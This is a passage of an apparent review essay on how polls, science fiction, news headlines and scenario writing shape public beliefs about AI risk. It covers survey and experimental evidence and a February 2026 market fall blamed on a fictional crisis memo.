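The first result, from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), is based on 3,008 registered voters. The second is from an online poll of 2,064 adults by Public First, a London research firm, for the political news site Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of these adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The third is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

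The polls in the table asked three different questions, so their results don't show that belief in extinction more than doubled over the summer. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent might well call the risk "moderate" and be somewhat concerned about it, but deny that extinction is likely. The first poll also covered only registered voters. Events may have had some effect too, since the September polls followed the Hugging Face attack and a well-publicised warning from a researcher who had just left Anthropic, but the differences between the questions make it impossible to tell how much.

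News outlets then simplified the Politico result. Landymore (2026) titled an article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, and Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But the published question was about the size of a risk, and people can rate a risk as moderate without being afraid of it.

Jain's own title has the opposite problem. Only 6 per cent of the voters in that poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That doesn't mean they "don't care", since a voter could think AI will eventually kill everyone and still worry more about this year's rent. If agenda-setting theory is right, the 6 per cent figure should have risen after the heavy coverage of July and September, whatever happened to beliefs about extinction.

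Fear of AI acting alone is common, but fear of the people using it is stronger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac made people choose between the two, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about autonomous agents. This suggests that the public did not take its idea of the danger directly from *The Terminator*.

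The answers a poll offers also affect support for remedies. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31 per cent favoured continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development may want something in between.

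According to Landymore, only 26 per cent of Politico's respondents thought AI companies' warnings of doom were a marketing stunt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans must therefore distrust the people giving the warnings without dismissing what they say.

### Imagining a future and expecting it

People can describe a future in detail without thinking it will happen. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) built the interviews in *Envisioning AI futures* around this difference. They use "imagine" to mean being able to picture and describe a future, however unlikely it is, and "expect" to mean thinking it will probably happen.

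Researchers interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, who were not studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They interviewed 30 of the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Each student described a very bad future involving AI and robots and a very good one, without having to consider whether either was likely. Separately, the students said what they thought would probably happen.

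Students easily came up with bad futures, such as wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, as in the film *WALL-E*. About a third used the name of a film as shorthand. One student, asked to describe a distant, negative future, said, "Like the Matrix!"

Students described good futures more vaguely, saying that healthcare and education would improve and robots would wash the dishes. Very few could name a film with an attractive future, and their examples were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which is exactly a utopia. *Elysium*, for example, is about a ruined Earth whose rich inhabitants have moved into orbit. Some students seem to have drawn on the pleasant scenes in these films that come before things go wrong.

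In the bad futures, machines had overturned society, often a century or two from now, while the good futures looked like the present with better appliances. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference in how well people can describe bad and good futures an "imagination gap".

But most of the students believed that the films exaggerated a real problem. One said that they all had some truth in them but were "terribly amplified". Only two of the 60 thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. A few found the films so gloomy that they became more positive about AI.

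This partly contradicts the theory of availability, which predicts that futures the students could picture so easily would seem likely to them. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not think such things would happen. Someone filling in an online poll has less time for second thoughts. The films may still have raised the students' estimates, and the students might have dismissed a robot uprising altogether if they had never heard of one.

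The distinction between imagining and expecting also helps explain the extinction polls. A student who thinks machines might take over in 200 years could honestly tell Politico that the risk is moderate and tell Jain that AI is not a priority. A pollster who wants to measure expectation needs to specify a date and, ideally, a probability.

### Where the students thought their ideas came from

Of the 60 students, 52 said science fiction had influenced them. Seven of the other eight had brought it up without prompting. In total, 50 students brought it up unprompted, although only 15 liked the genre. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students had picked up the story from jokes, friends and the internet, so counting the films people have watched will miss much of their exposure.

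Mentioning a film doesn't prove that it shaped a belief. A student may already fear losing control of machines and use the Terminator as a quick way to say so. The interviews also encouraged such references, because the interviewer asked for an extreme future with robots in it. In a large American survey in 2020, only 11 per cent of people mentioned science fiction when asked to write the first thing that came to mind about AI. People may use films to describe a disaster when asked for one, but films may play a much smaller part in how they usually think about AI.

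Vicsek and Pinter think the imagination gap arises because popular culture depicts far more bad futures than good ones. The bad futures in the answers closely resembled films, which supports this explanation. But good futures may be harder to describe regardless of what films show. One student pointed out that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for a story. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people to describe good and bad futures involving a technology that film-makers have ignored.

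The later students relied less on films. In the first wave, several had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new programs made the films look more plausible, others that the programs showed that the films exaggerated. Because the two waves involved different students, the comparison cannot show that any individual's views changed.

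Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that 60 young, educated people in one capital city cannot represent the public, and that older people may have seen fewer dystopias. They expect the results to be relevant elsewhere because Hollywood is dominant in Hungary, which is reasonable for much of Europe but less so for countries with their own traditions of robot stories. They also argue that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it hard to work towards one. That is plausible, but the interviews did not cover participants' actions.

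### What viewers and readers believe

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) found that people who had seen more robot films were less negative about robots, the opposite of what we would expect if such films made people dislike them. They asked 287 people which of 12 films they had seen, from *Metropolis* to *Wall-E*, and measured their attitudes with 11 questions. The correlation between the number of films seen and negative attitudes was −.281, so film viewing accounted for about 8 per cent of the differences in attitude. People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E*, which have likeable robots, had slightly warmer attitudes. Having seen *The Terminator* or *2001* made no significant difference.

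This is weak evidence that robot films reassure people. Nearly half of the sample had bought tickets to a London event where the audience dressed up for a film whose title the organisers kept secret. Riek and colleagues suggest that science fiction fans may already like technology. The answers are also from 2010, when hardly anyone had a robot more advanced than a robot vacuum cleaner.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a much better sample. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. This survey is also dated, because it predates ChatGPT. It measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

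Over the six months, people who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI than those who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to positive coverage. Of the 114 American news stories they examined from that period, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger that might get out of hand. If this explanation is right, the much gloomier coverage of late 2026 should have the opposite effect on regular readers.

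Science fiction viewing had no overall relationship with support for AI, at the start or over time. Frequent viewers were also no more likely to mention the dangers of AI when asked for their first thought about it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the effects of menacing and friendly portrayals of machines may cancel each other out.

The relationship varied with people's other habits. Among regular followers of technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who did not watch it. Among the fans, however, those who often talked about technology scored only 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did, perhaps because people talk more about the frightening films. These combinations of habits explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later attitudes, and Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of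 them.

A single score for support can also miss mixed feelings. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. People who followed technology news or watched science fiction were more likely to support AI art, but also to believe that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Heavy users of both kinds of media may simply have more opinions about AI, good and bad. The article also cites a 2022 study by Nader and colleagues as evidence that entertainment can influence attitudes to AI.

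More recent American data suggest that people's general media habits only weakly predict their views of AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used Annenberg surveys of about 1,600 people a year. Respondents rated AI scientists and their work on 13 points, such as whether the scientists were trustworthy and whether their work had unintended consequences. Media habits and political ideology together explained 16.5 per cent of the variation in these ratings in 2024 and 6.7 per cent in 2025. For science in general, the figures were 35.3 and 37.7 per cent.

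The surveys asked about media habits in March 2023, nearly two years before the last ratings, and people may have changed their habits since. But the same answers predicted views of science in general equally well in 2024 and 2025, so old data cannot be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that partisan outlets had not yet given their audiences a settled line on AI, as they had on climate change. In 2025, the only habits with a significant link to views of AI were using centrist outlets and social media, and both were associated with slightly better opinions of it. Walter and colleagues leave open whether media exposure caused any of this.

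### From association to influence

Reverse causation could explain some of these associations, since people who like AI have a reason to read technology news. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for each person's attitude in March 2020 and looking only at later changes. But they report media habits only from the first interview, so they could not check whether people who came to like AI more then read more about it.

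Personality may also explain some associations. Curious people might watch more science fiction, try more new programs and worry less about them. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, religion, politics and reliance on technology, but not for personality.

The effect of using AI is harder to separate from the effect of what people have read about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or pessimists may avoid it. The share of non-users rose from 16 to 21 per cent between spring and summer, so some non-users may have tried AI and given up. Heavy users had also heard, read or seen more about AI, so comparing people who had heard a lot with people who had heard little would partly compare users with non-users. Use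 does not reassure everyone, because adults under 30 were more likely than people over 65 to have used AI and were also more pessimistic about it.

Political identity influences both what people read and what they fear. In a September 2026 Associated Press poll reported by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The parties were closer on extinction. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. These patterns may not last. In 2020, Brewer and colleagues found Republicans less favourable to AI than Democrats, but in both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect it to harm the country.

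Real events complicate comparisons over time. Pew's figures jumped between 2022 and 2023, as millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time and prominent scientists began warning the public. The news and the chatbot may both have worried people, and their effects can't be separated using a national percentage.

The summer of 2026 provides a rough test of whether worse coverage quickly makes people more pessimistic about AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 per cent of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. CARMA found that news coverage of AI became much less positive within a few months, but the figure did not rise and was 53 per cent at the end of September. However, the question was about daily life, and respondents may not have thought an attack on a software company's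 computers was relevant to it. Six months is also too short to show slower effects of the kind cultivation theory predicts.

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether the viewing or the worry came first. It also lets researchers compare each person's answers over time, which reduces the influence of fixed differences in personality or upbringing. Ideally, researchers would ask about both media use and beliefs every time. Even then, something else in a person's life, such as losing a job, could affect both.

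Annenberg's 2026 surveys form a panel of this kind, as 1,241 people answered both. The share who thought AI would have a negative effect on the country fell by only 1.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The second round ended on 19 July, before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, so the answers could reflect little of the reaction. Over the same months, the share who opposed new data centres in their area, which house the computers that run AI, rose by 12.5 points. Some opinions about AI can therefore change quickly, but the published results do not include what people watched or which news they followed, so they cannot show whether news coverage, electricity bills or neighbours changed people's minds.

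## Experiments: what changes when people see a story or a headline

*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) reviews nine studies and concludes that hostile machines in science fiction significantly increase people's fear of AI. None of the nine seems to have been a randomised experiment. One, by Cave and Dihal, catalogues hopes and fears in stories and does not study audiences. In another, an American survey, Liang and Lee found that people who watched science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, but the correlation was .06, so viewing accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the differences in fear.

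Researchers who decided at random who would see a story or a headline have found smaller and patchier effects than Bo and colleagues describe.

### Headlines about extinction

The largest of these experiments were about headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

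Participants in three groups each read five headlines with the opening lines of the articles. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

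In February, participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. This wording combines two questions, since someone may think AI could cause a catastrophe but probably won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem, and in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked for all three ratings.

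The headlines about existential risk raised the capability rating for such risks by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's four-point range. In June Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a scale from 1 to 10. There the rating rose by 0.31 points, only 3 per cent of the range, and the rise was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

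They needed this correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time (p < .05). With 69 tests, three or four would pass on average even if the headlines had no effect. Adjusting the p values accounts for this by making the standard stricter.

The next table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings of immediate harms. Adjusted p values are in brackets.

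| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (below .01) | +0.12 (.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (.37) | +0.07 (.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (.051) | +0.11 (.67) |

Only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in May suggests that extinction headlines make present harms seem less serious. The fall was about 5 per cent of the scale's length and narrowly missed significance after the correction. In June, with a larger sample, the rating rose slightly. The margin of error calculated from the June figures is about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as May's is very unlikely in that group.

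Chance is the simplest explanation for the result in May. Each participant in May rated only one randomly chosen harm of each kind, whereas everyone in June rated all of them, which gives a steadier measure. But half of the May sample was British and the June sample was entirely American, so a real effect in Britain remains possible. The same caution applies to the rise of 0.18 in February. It suggested that reading about extinction also makes people more worried about present harms, but it too weakened when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

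In June, people in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since it asked them to assume that the outcome had happened. Perhaps people who find a catastrophe far-fetched give it lower ratings on every question, or perhaps a ten-point scale doesn't go high enough to separate the two.

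### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The complaint that talk of AI doomsday is a distraction became prominent after the release of ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 editorial in which Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and an article in Scientific American by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender. Many of the experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had made the same complaint about stories of superintelligence.

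Experiments have found little support for the idea that readers who worry more about one AI risk will worry less about others. Headlines that raised concern about extinction did not consistently lower concern about biased decisions and lost jobs. However, people using a rating scale don't have to choose between harms, so a worried person can give every harm a 9. A harder test would be to ask people to divide a sum of money between two campaigns, or to pick three articles to read out of ten.

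The charge can also be that articles about extinction take newspaper space from articles about other harms. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because they compared reading about extinction with reading nothing. If articles about wrongly refused benefits make readers more concerned about that problem, replacing one with an article about extinction would leave readers less concerned about it than they might have been, even if the extinction article itself had no effect on that concern.

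Funders' money and legislators' time are limited too. A foundation that spends $10 million on research into loss of control cannot give the same money to lawyers for benefit claimants. To show that institutions are being distracted, a researcher would need their budgets and timetables, and some evidence of what they would otherwise have done. The critics may be right about institutions, but they can no longer assume that ordinary readers respond the way they described.

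### Hopeful words, alarming words and pictures of the Terminator

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested words and pictures together. The experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that members of the team also used to study science fiction viewing. The sample was nationally representative, unlike Prolific's volunteers.

Participants read a definition of AI, and most then read one or both of two further sentences. The "social progress" sentence was about AI making people safer, improving lives and solving many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" sentence was about AI bringing many dangers, disrupting lives and perhaps ending humanity. The pictures also varied. Some people saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, some saw two real household robots, and some saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and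 Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The rest saw no pictures.

Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. People who read neither averaged 2.50, and people who read both averaged 2.55. Only the gap between the hopeful and alarming sentences was statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues put it at .17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who had read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the sentences made no difference.

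The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the words. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Siri and the smart speaker, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming sentence with Skynet and Ultron. This gap, 12 per cent of the scale's length, probably exaggerates the true difference, because these were the two most extreme of 16 groups of only about 120 people each.

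Javorsky complained that pictures of the Terminator make serious warnings look silly. The experiment found no sign of this. Among people who read the warning, support for AI was lowest when the Terminator appeared beside it. But Bingaman and colleagues asked whether people wanted to develop, fund or ban AI, not whether they believed the warning. The definition also mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", which may have influenced everyone, including people who read neither sentence, by bringing HAL to mind before they saw a picture.

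In her master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave people more to read but found less of an effect. She edited a New York Times article about emotion-recognition software into four versions, and 176 students at an American university each read one. The "social progress" version described benefits for medicine and nutrition. The "Pandora's box" version described how insurers might charge customers more if they seemed depressed, and how employers might give bored staff more work. A third version contained both sets of passages, and a fourth contained neither.

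The versions made no significant difference to students' fear, their view of AI's safety or their opinion of its effect on society. The only significant result was that hope and enthusiasm were higher than expected when students read about the benefits and the dangers together. Obozintsev suggests that readers find the benefits more believable when an article also admits the dangers. That may be true, but she ran more than 30 tests without correcting for the number of tests, and one or two significant results would be expected by chance.

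The thesis also doesn't show that articles have no effect. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, an effect the size of the one Bingaman and colleagues found would reach significance only about one time in five. Obozintsev also didn't check whether the students had read the article, and the "Pandora's box" version described a fairly mild threat, an intrusive insurance company. Whichever version they were given, most students who were asked what came to mind about AI described a threat to humanity. Several mentioned Skynet or a robot apocalypse, which have little to do with software that reads faces, so they evidently had these ideas before the experiment.

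### A whole film, and two weeks later

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues used a stronger treatment than a headline. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The students answered questions right after the film and again about 16 days later.

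Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a robot could do for an elderly person. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale immediately after the film and 0.97 two weeks later, by far the largest effect in any of these experiments. But it may partly reflect memory of the film, which shows a robot doing chores, because one of the statements students rated was that they could name several chores such a robot might do.

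The film had no significant effect on how willing students were to use such a robot themselves or for a relative. Chance could easily explain the differences of 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later. Appel and colleagues still conclude that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robot tended to feel that it fitted their own values, and students who felt this were more willing to use one.

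That conclusion is too strong. Appel and colleagues assigned the films at random, but not the clear ideas or the values, so the later links in the chain are correlations. The last link also joins two very similar questions, since a student who thinks care robots fit her principles will naturally say she might use one. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a robot better might put some people off, which would hide an increase among others, or that the sample was too small to detect an overall effect.

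The results also did not support the main prediction of transportation theory, since students who were more absorbed in the film did not change more than the others. Only 29 people watched *Robot and Frank*, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

*Robot and Frank* is also a friendly film. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film in which a new technology is the dangerous result of human arrogance might have a more negative effect. None of the experiments described here showed anyone such a film in full, so the popular belief that *The Terminator* made people afraid of AI still lacks a direct test.

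### Stories that help people think of harms

Defenders of fiction say that it helps people imagine dangers, which is different from persuading them that the dangers are likely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. They asked 45 people, most with technical backgrounds, to fill in a form about a healthcare AI system, including the good and harm it might do. One group only filled in the form. Another first read short stories, written by a language model, in which such systems helped or hurt people. The third discussed stories with simulated experts before filling in the form.

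In the group without stories, 79 per cent of the harms named fell into three of 17 categories: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. Answers from the other two groups ranged more widely. Only people who had discussed the stories mentioned cultural harms, political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

Zhao and colleagues measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers fall evenly across many categories. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common categories that would produce the same spread. The entropy was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with discussion, or about 5, 8 and 13 categories. The range of benefits widened too, so the stories did not simply make people gloomier.

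This is the best experimental support for fiction's defenders, but the study was small, averaging 15 people per group, and the two coders who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Some participants may have repeated harms they had just read about. The study also did not test whether the extra harms were likely or preventable, so a longer list is not necessarily a better one.

Stories may have more influence when people help to write them. Researchers at the University of Michigan built a system that people use to write about their own lives under different government policies. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments on science funding and satellite cybersecurity. Writing a personal scenario made the danger feel closer than a ready-made scenario did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Because the experiments were on these topics, the results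 may not carry over to AI risk.

But support for the policies did not rise in proportion to this feeling. The effect on attitudes was 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with people who had written about something unrelated, the effect for science funding was 0.10 and not significant. A campaigner who makes a danger feel personal may therefore still not win support for a remedy. The effect might have been larger for satellites because few people already had an opinion about satellite security. If so, stories about obscure harms from AI might change more minds than familiar stories about killer robots.

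### Giving experts something to read

People who already know a subject well may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those he invited. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random.

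One text was an essay by Stuart Russell on why it is hard to make AI do what people want. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that focuses on other technologies. The third was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very rapid progress in the near future. The fourth, the baseline, was a Wired article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention existential risk.

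Concern about catastrophe rose slightly after the reading, but not significantly, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. One respondent dismissed their text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest change. Many also had little room to become more concerned, since 77 per cent had agreed before reading anything that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

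Field argues that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety, since the least concerned people in his survey were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. His experiment gives this explanation little support, because reading the arguments should have reduced the scepticism if ignorance of them was the cause. But the excerpt took less than five minutes to read, which may not be enough.

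A survey at Harvard University appears to show a larger change, but it had no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after an event about existential risk from AI. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that it should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. The attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried than most people. They also knew that the organisers wanted to compare their views before and after, which may have encouraged some to report a change.

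### How long an effect lasts, and what remains untested

The table compares the six experiments on AI. Group sizes are approximate averages.

| Experiment | People per group | Material | Last measurement | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 750 to 1,200 | Five headlines | Same session | AI seems more capable of catastrophe, by 6 to 7% of the scale |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 480 per wording | One or two sentences, with or without pictures | Same session | Support differs by 4 to 5% of the scale between hopeful and alarming wording |
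| Obozintsev | 44 | A news article | Same session | None that is reliable |
| Appel and colleagues | 28 | A full-length film | Two weeks later | Clearer idea of robots, by 24% of the scale, but no greater willingness to use them |
| Zhao and colleagues | 15 | Short stories, with or without discussion | Same session | A wider range of harms and benefits |
| Field | 22 | A short excerpt | Same session | None that is significant |

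The experiments with the most absorbing material have the fewest participants, largely because showing someone a headline is much cheaper than showing them a film. As a result, the evidence about stories comes from studies of a few dozen people each and is less precise than the evidence about headlines and single sentences.

Whether a small effect matters depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a set of headlines raises a rating by 0.25 points, someone reads one such set every week, and half of the effect wears off before the next. The total rise levels off at 0.5 points. If nine-tenths of the effect wears off each week, the rise never exceeds 0.28. If none of it wears off, the rating keeps climbing until it reaches the top of the scale. Cultivation theory depends on something like the last case, and these experiments cannot show which case is closest to the truth. Only Appel and colleagues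 followed up with their participants, and they found a lasting effect on ideas of what robots do, but not on willingness to use them. A quick decline is not certain either, because Appel and Richter reported in a 2007 article about fiction in general that its persuasive effects grew over time.

The experiments with headlines date from 2024. Readers who have since followed the attack on Hugging Face may take a warning about loss of control more seriously, or may have already made up their minds.

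A film's effect is hard to explain because the film changes many things at once. Skynet becomes self-aware and escapes human control in the same few minutes, so a viewer's alarm could come from either. Researchers can separate the two by using written descriptions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an invented AI as autonomous in one experiment and as sentient in another. Researchers can use a similar method to study the disputed effects of words such as "rogue". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied the wording of briefings about AI's risks and examined whether readers then described AI in more human terms themselves.

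Short descriptions are easy to control but feel little like the future they describe. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) suggests that many experimenters avoid studying imagined technologies because it is hard to know whether the results are valid. It proposes more immersive simulations, in which people act within a possible future as well as giving opinions about it. These could help researchers study how people respond to household robots or hiring software, but a danger nobody has seen before would be harder to simulate.

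None of the six experiments tested satire. Obozintsev recommended doing so in 2018, citing Brewer and McKnight's finding that satirical television programmes influenced viewers' perceptions of climate change. In a simple test for AI, researchers could show half of a group the scene in *Silicon Valley* in which Son of Anton removes the bugs by deleting the software. They could then ask everyone whether a real AI system might follow an instruction to the letter and ruin the work, and ask again a month later.

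## Stories said to have moved markets, officials and AI models

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small American research firm published a memo describing a fictional economic collapse caused by AI. American share prices fell by about 1 per cent the next day, and many people blamed the memo. Others have said that films led to presidential orders, and Anthropic has blamed stories about evil machines for the behaviour of its own models. Experiments on headlines cannot settle such claims because, for example, nobody can observe how share prices would have moved that Monday without the memo.

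### A report from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is scenario fiction, introduced in its preface as "a scenario, not a prediction". The rest is a fictional note to investors dated 30 June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak.

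In this future the trouble begins because AI works well. AI agents that write programs let companies build software they used to rent. Software firms have to cut their prices, so they dismiss staff and spend part of the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and because many software firms charge for each user, they lose a licence fee for every office worker their customers dismiss. Dismissed workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers earn less and replace more staff with AI to protect their profits.

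In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. It has quadrupled its AI budget and still cut its total costs by $15 million. A recession would therefore not slow AI purchases the way it slows factory construction. The memo calls this a "negative feedback loop", as The Economist did when describing the 2010 crash, though a loop in which each step strengthens the next is technically a positive one.

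AI agents also begin to shop on people's behalf. They compare every price instead of staying loyal to a delivery app such as DoorDash, and they avoid the card fees that support American Express and Capital One. The damage then spreads to lenders. The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, and banks regard their mortgages as very safe. But a product manager who earned $180,000 and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber can no longer spend as much or be relied on to repay a mortgage. Loans to software companies fail too, and some of the money behind them came from the savings of life insurance customers.

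The memo contains invented headlines, dated 2026 and 2027 and attributed to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, that could pass for real ones in a screenshot. Some people who had seen the whole memo still left out its main qualification. Invezz headlined *Citrini research* (2026) with the claim that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028. Fortune (2026) called the memo a "thought exercise" but also wrote that James van Geelen, the firm's founder, was warning of what was to come.

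### The fall on 23 February

Investors had plenty of other news to react to that Monday. President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10 to 15 per cent two days earlier, and *Stock Market Update* (2026), a closing report by Briefing.com, adds that the European Union was pausing its approval of a trade deal. A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws had been hurting the shares of cybersecurity firms. Anthropic also announced that Claude Code could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. *AI-linked fears roil some corners of Wall Street*, from Latest News Todays, puts that announcement at midday.

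The table compares companies that the memo names with others that it does not. Most of the price changes come from the Briefing.com report.

| Company | Change on 23 February | Named in the memo? | Other news about the company or its industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | No | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| Datadog | −11.3% | No | General fear of AI competition in software |
| CrowdStrike | −9.8% | No | Anthropic's security tool |
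| KKR | −8.9% | Yes | Worries about investments in software firms |
| Capital One | −8.8% | Yes | None in the closing reports |
| American Express | −7.2% | Yes | None in the closing reports |
| DoorDash | More than −6.5% | Yes | None in the closing reports |
| Blue Owl | −3.4% | Yes | Limits on withdrawals from its funds |

The memo does not name the three companies with the largest falls in the table. The best evidence for its influence comes from the payment companies, whose losses Briefing.com attributed to a fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners. That is one of the memo's more distinctive arguments, although Briefing.com's report did not mention the memo.

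Reporters disagreed about why stocks fell. In the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Choe (2026) put tariffs first and never mentioned the memo. Culp and Chauhan (2026) put AI fears ahead of tariffs in *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears*. The Edge Singapore linked the memo directly to falls in technology, delivery and payment shares. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". A columnist at TheStreet Pro instead blamed much of it on Anthropic.

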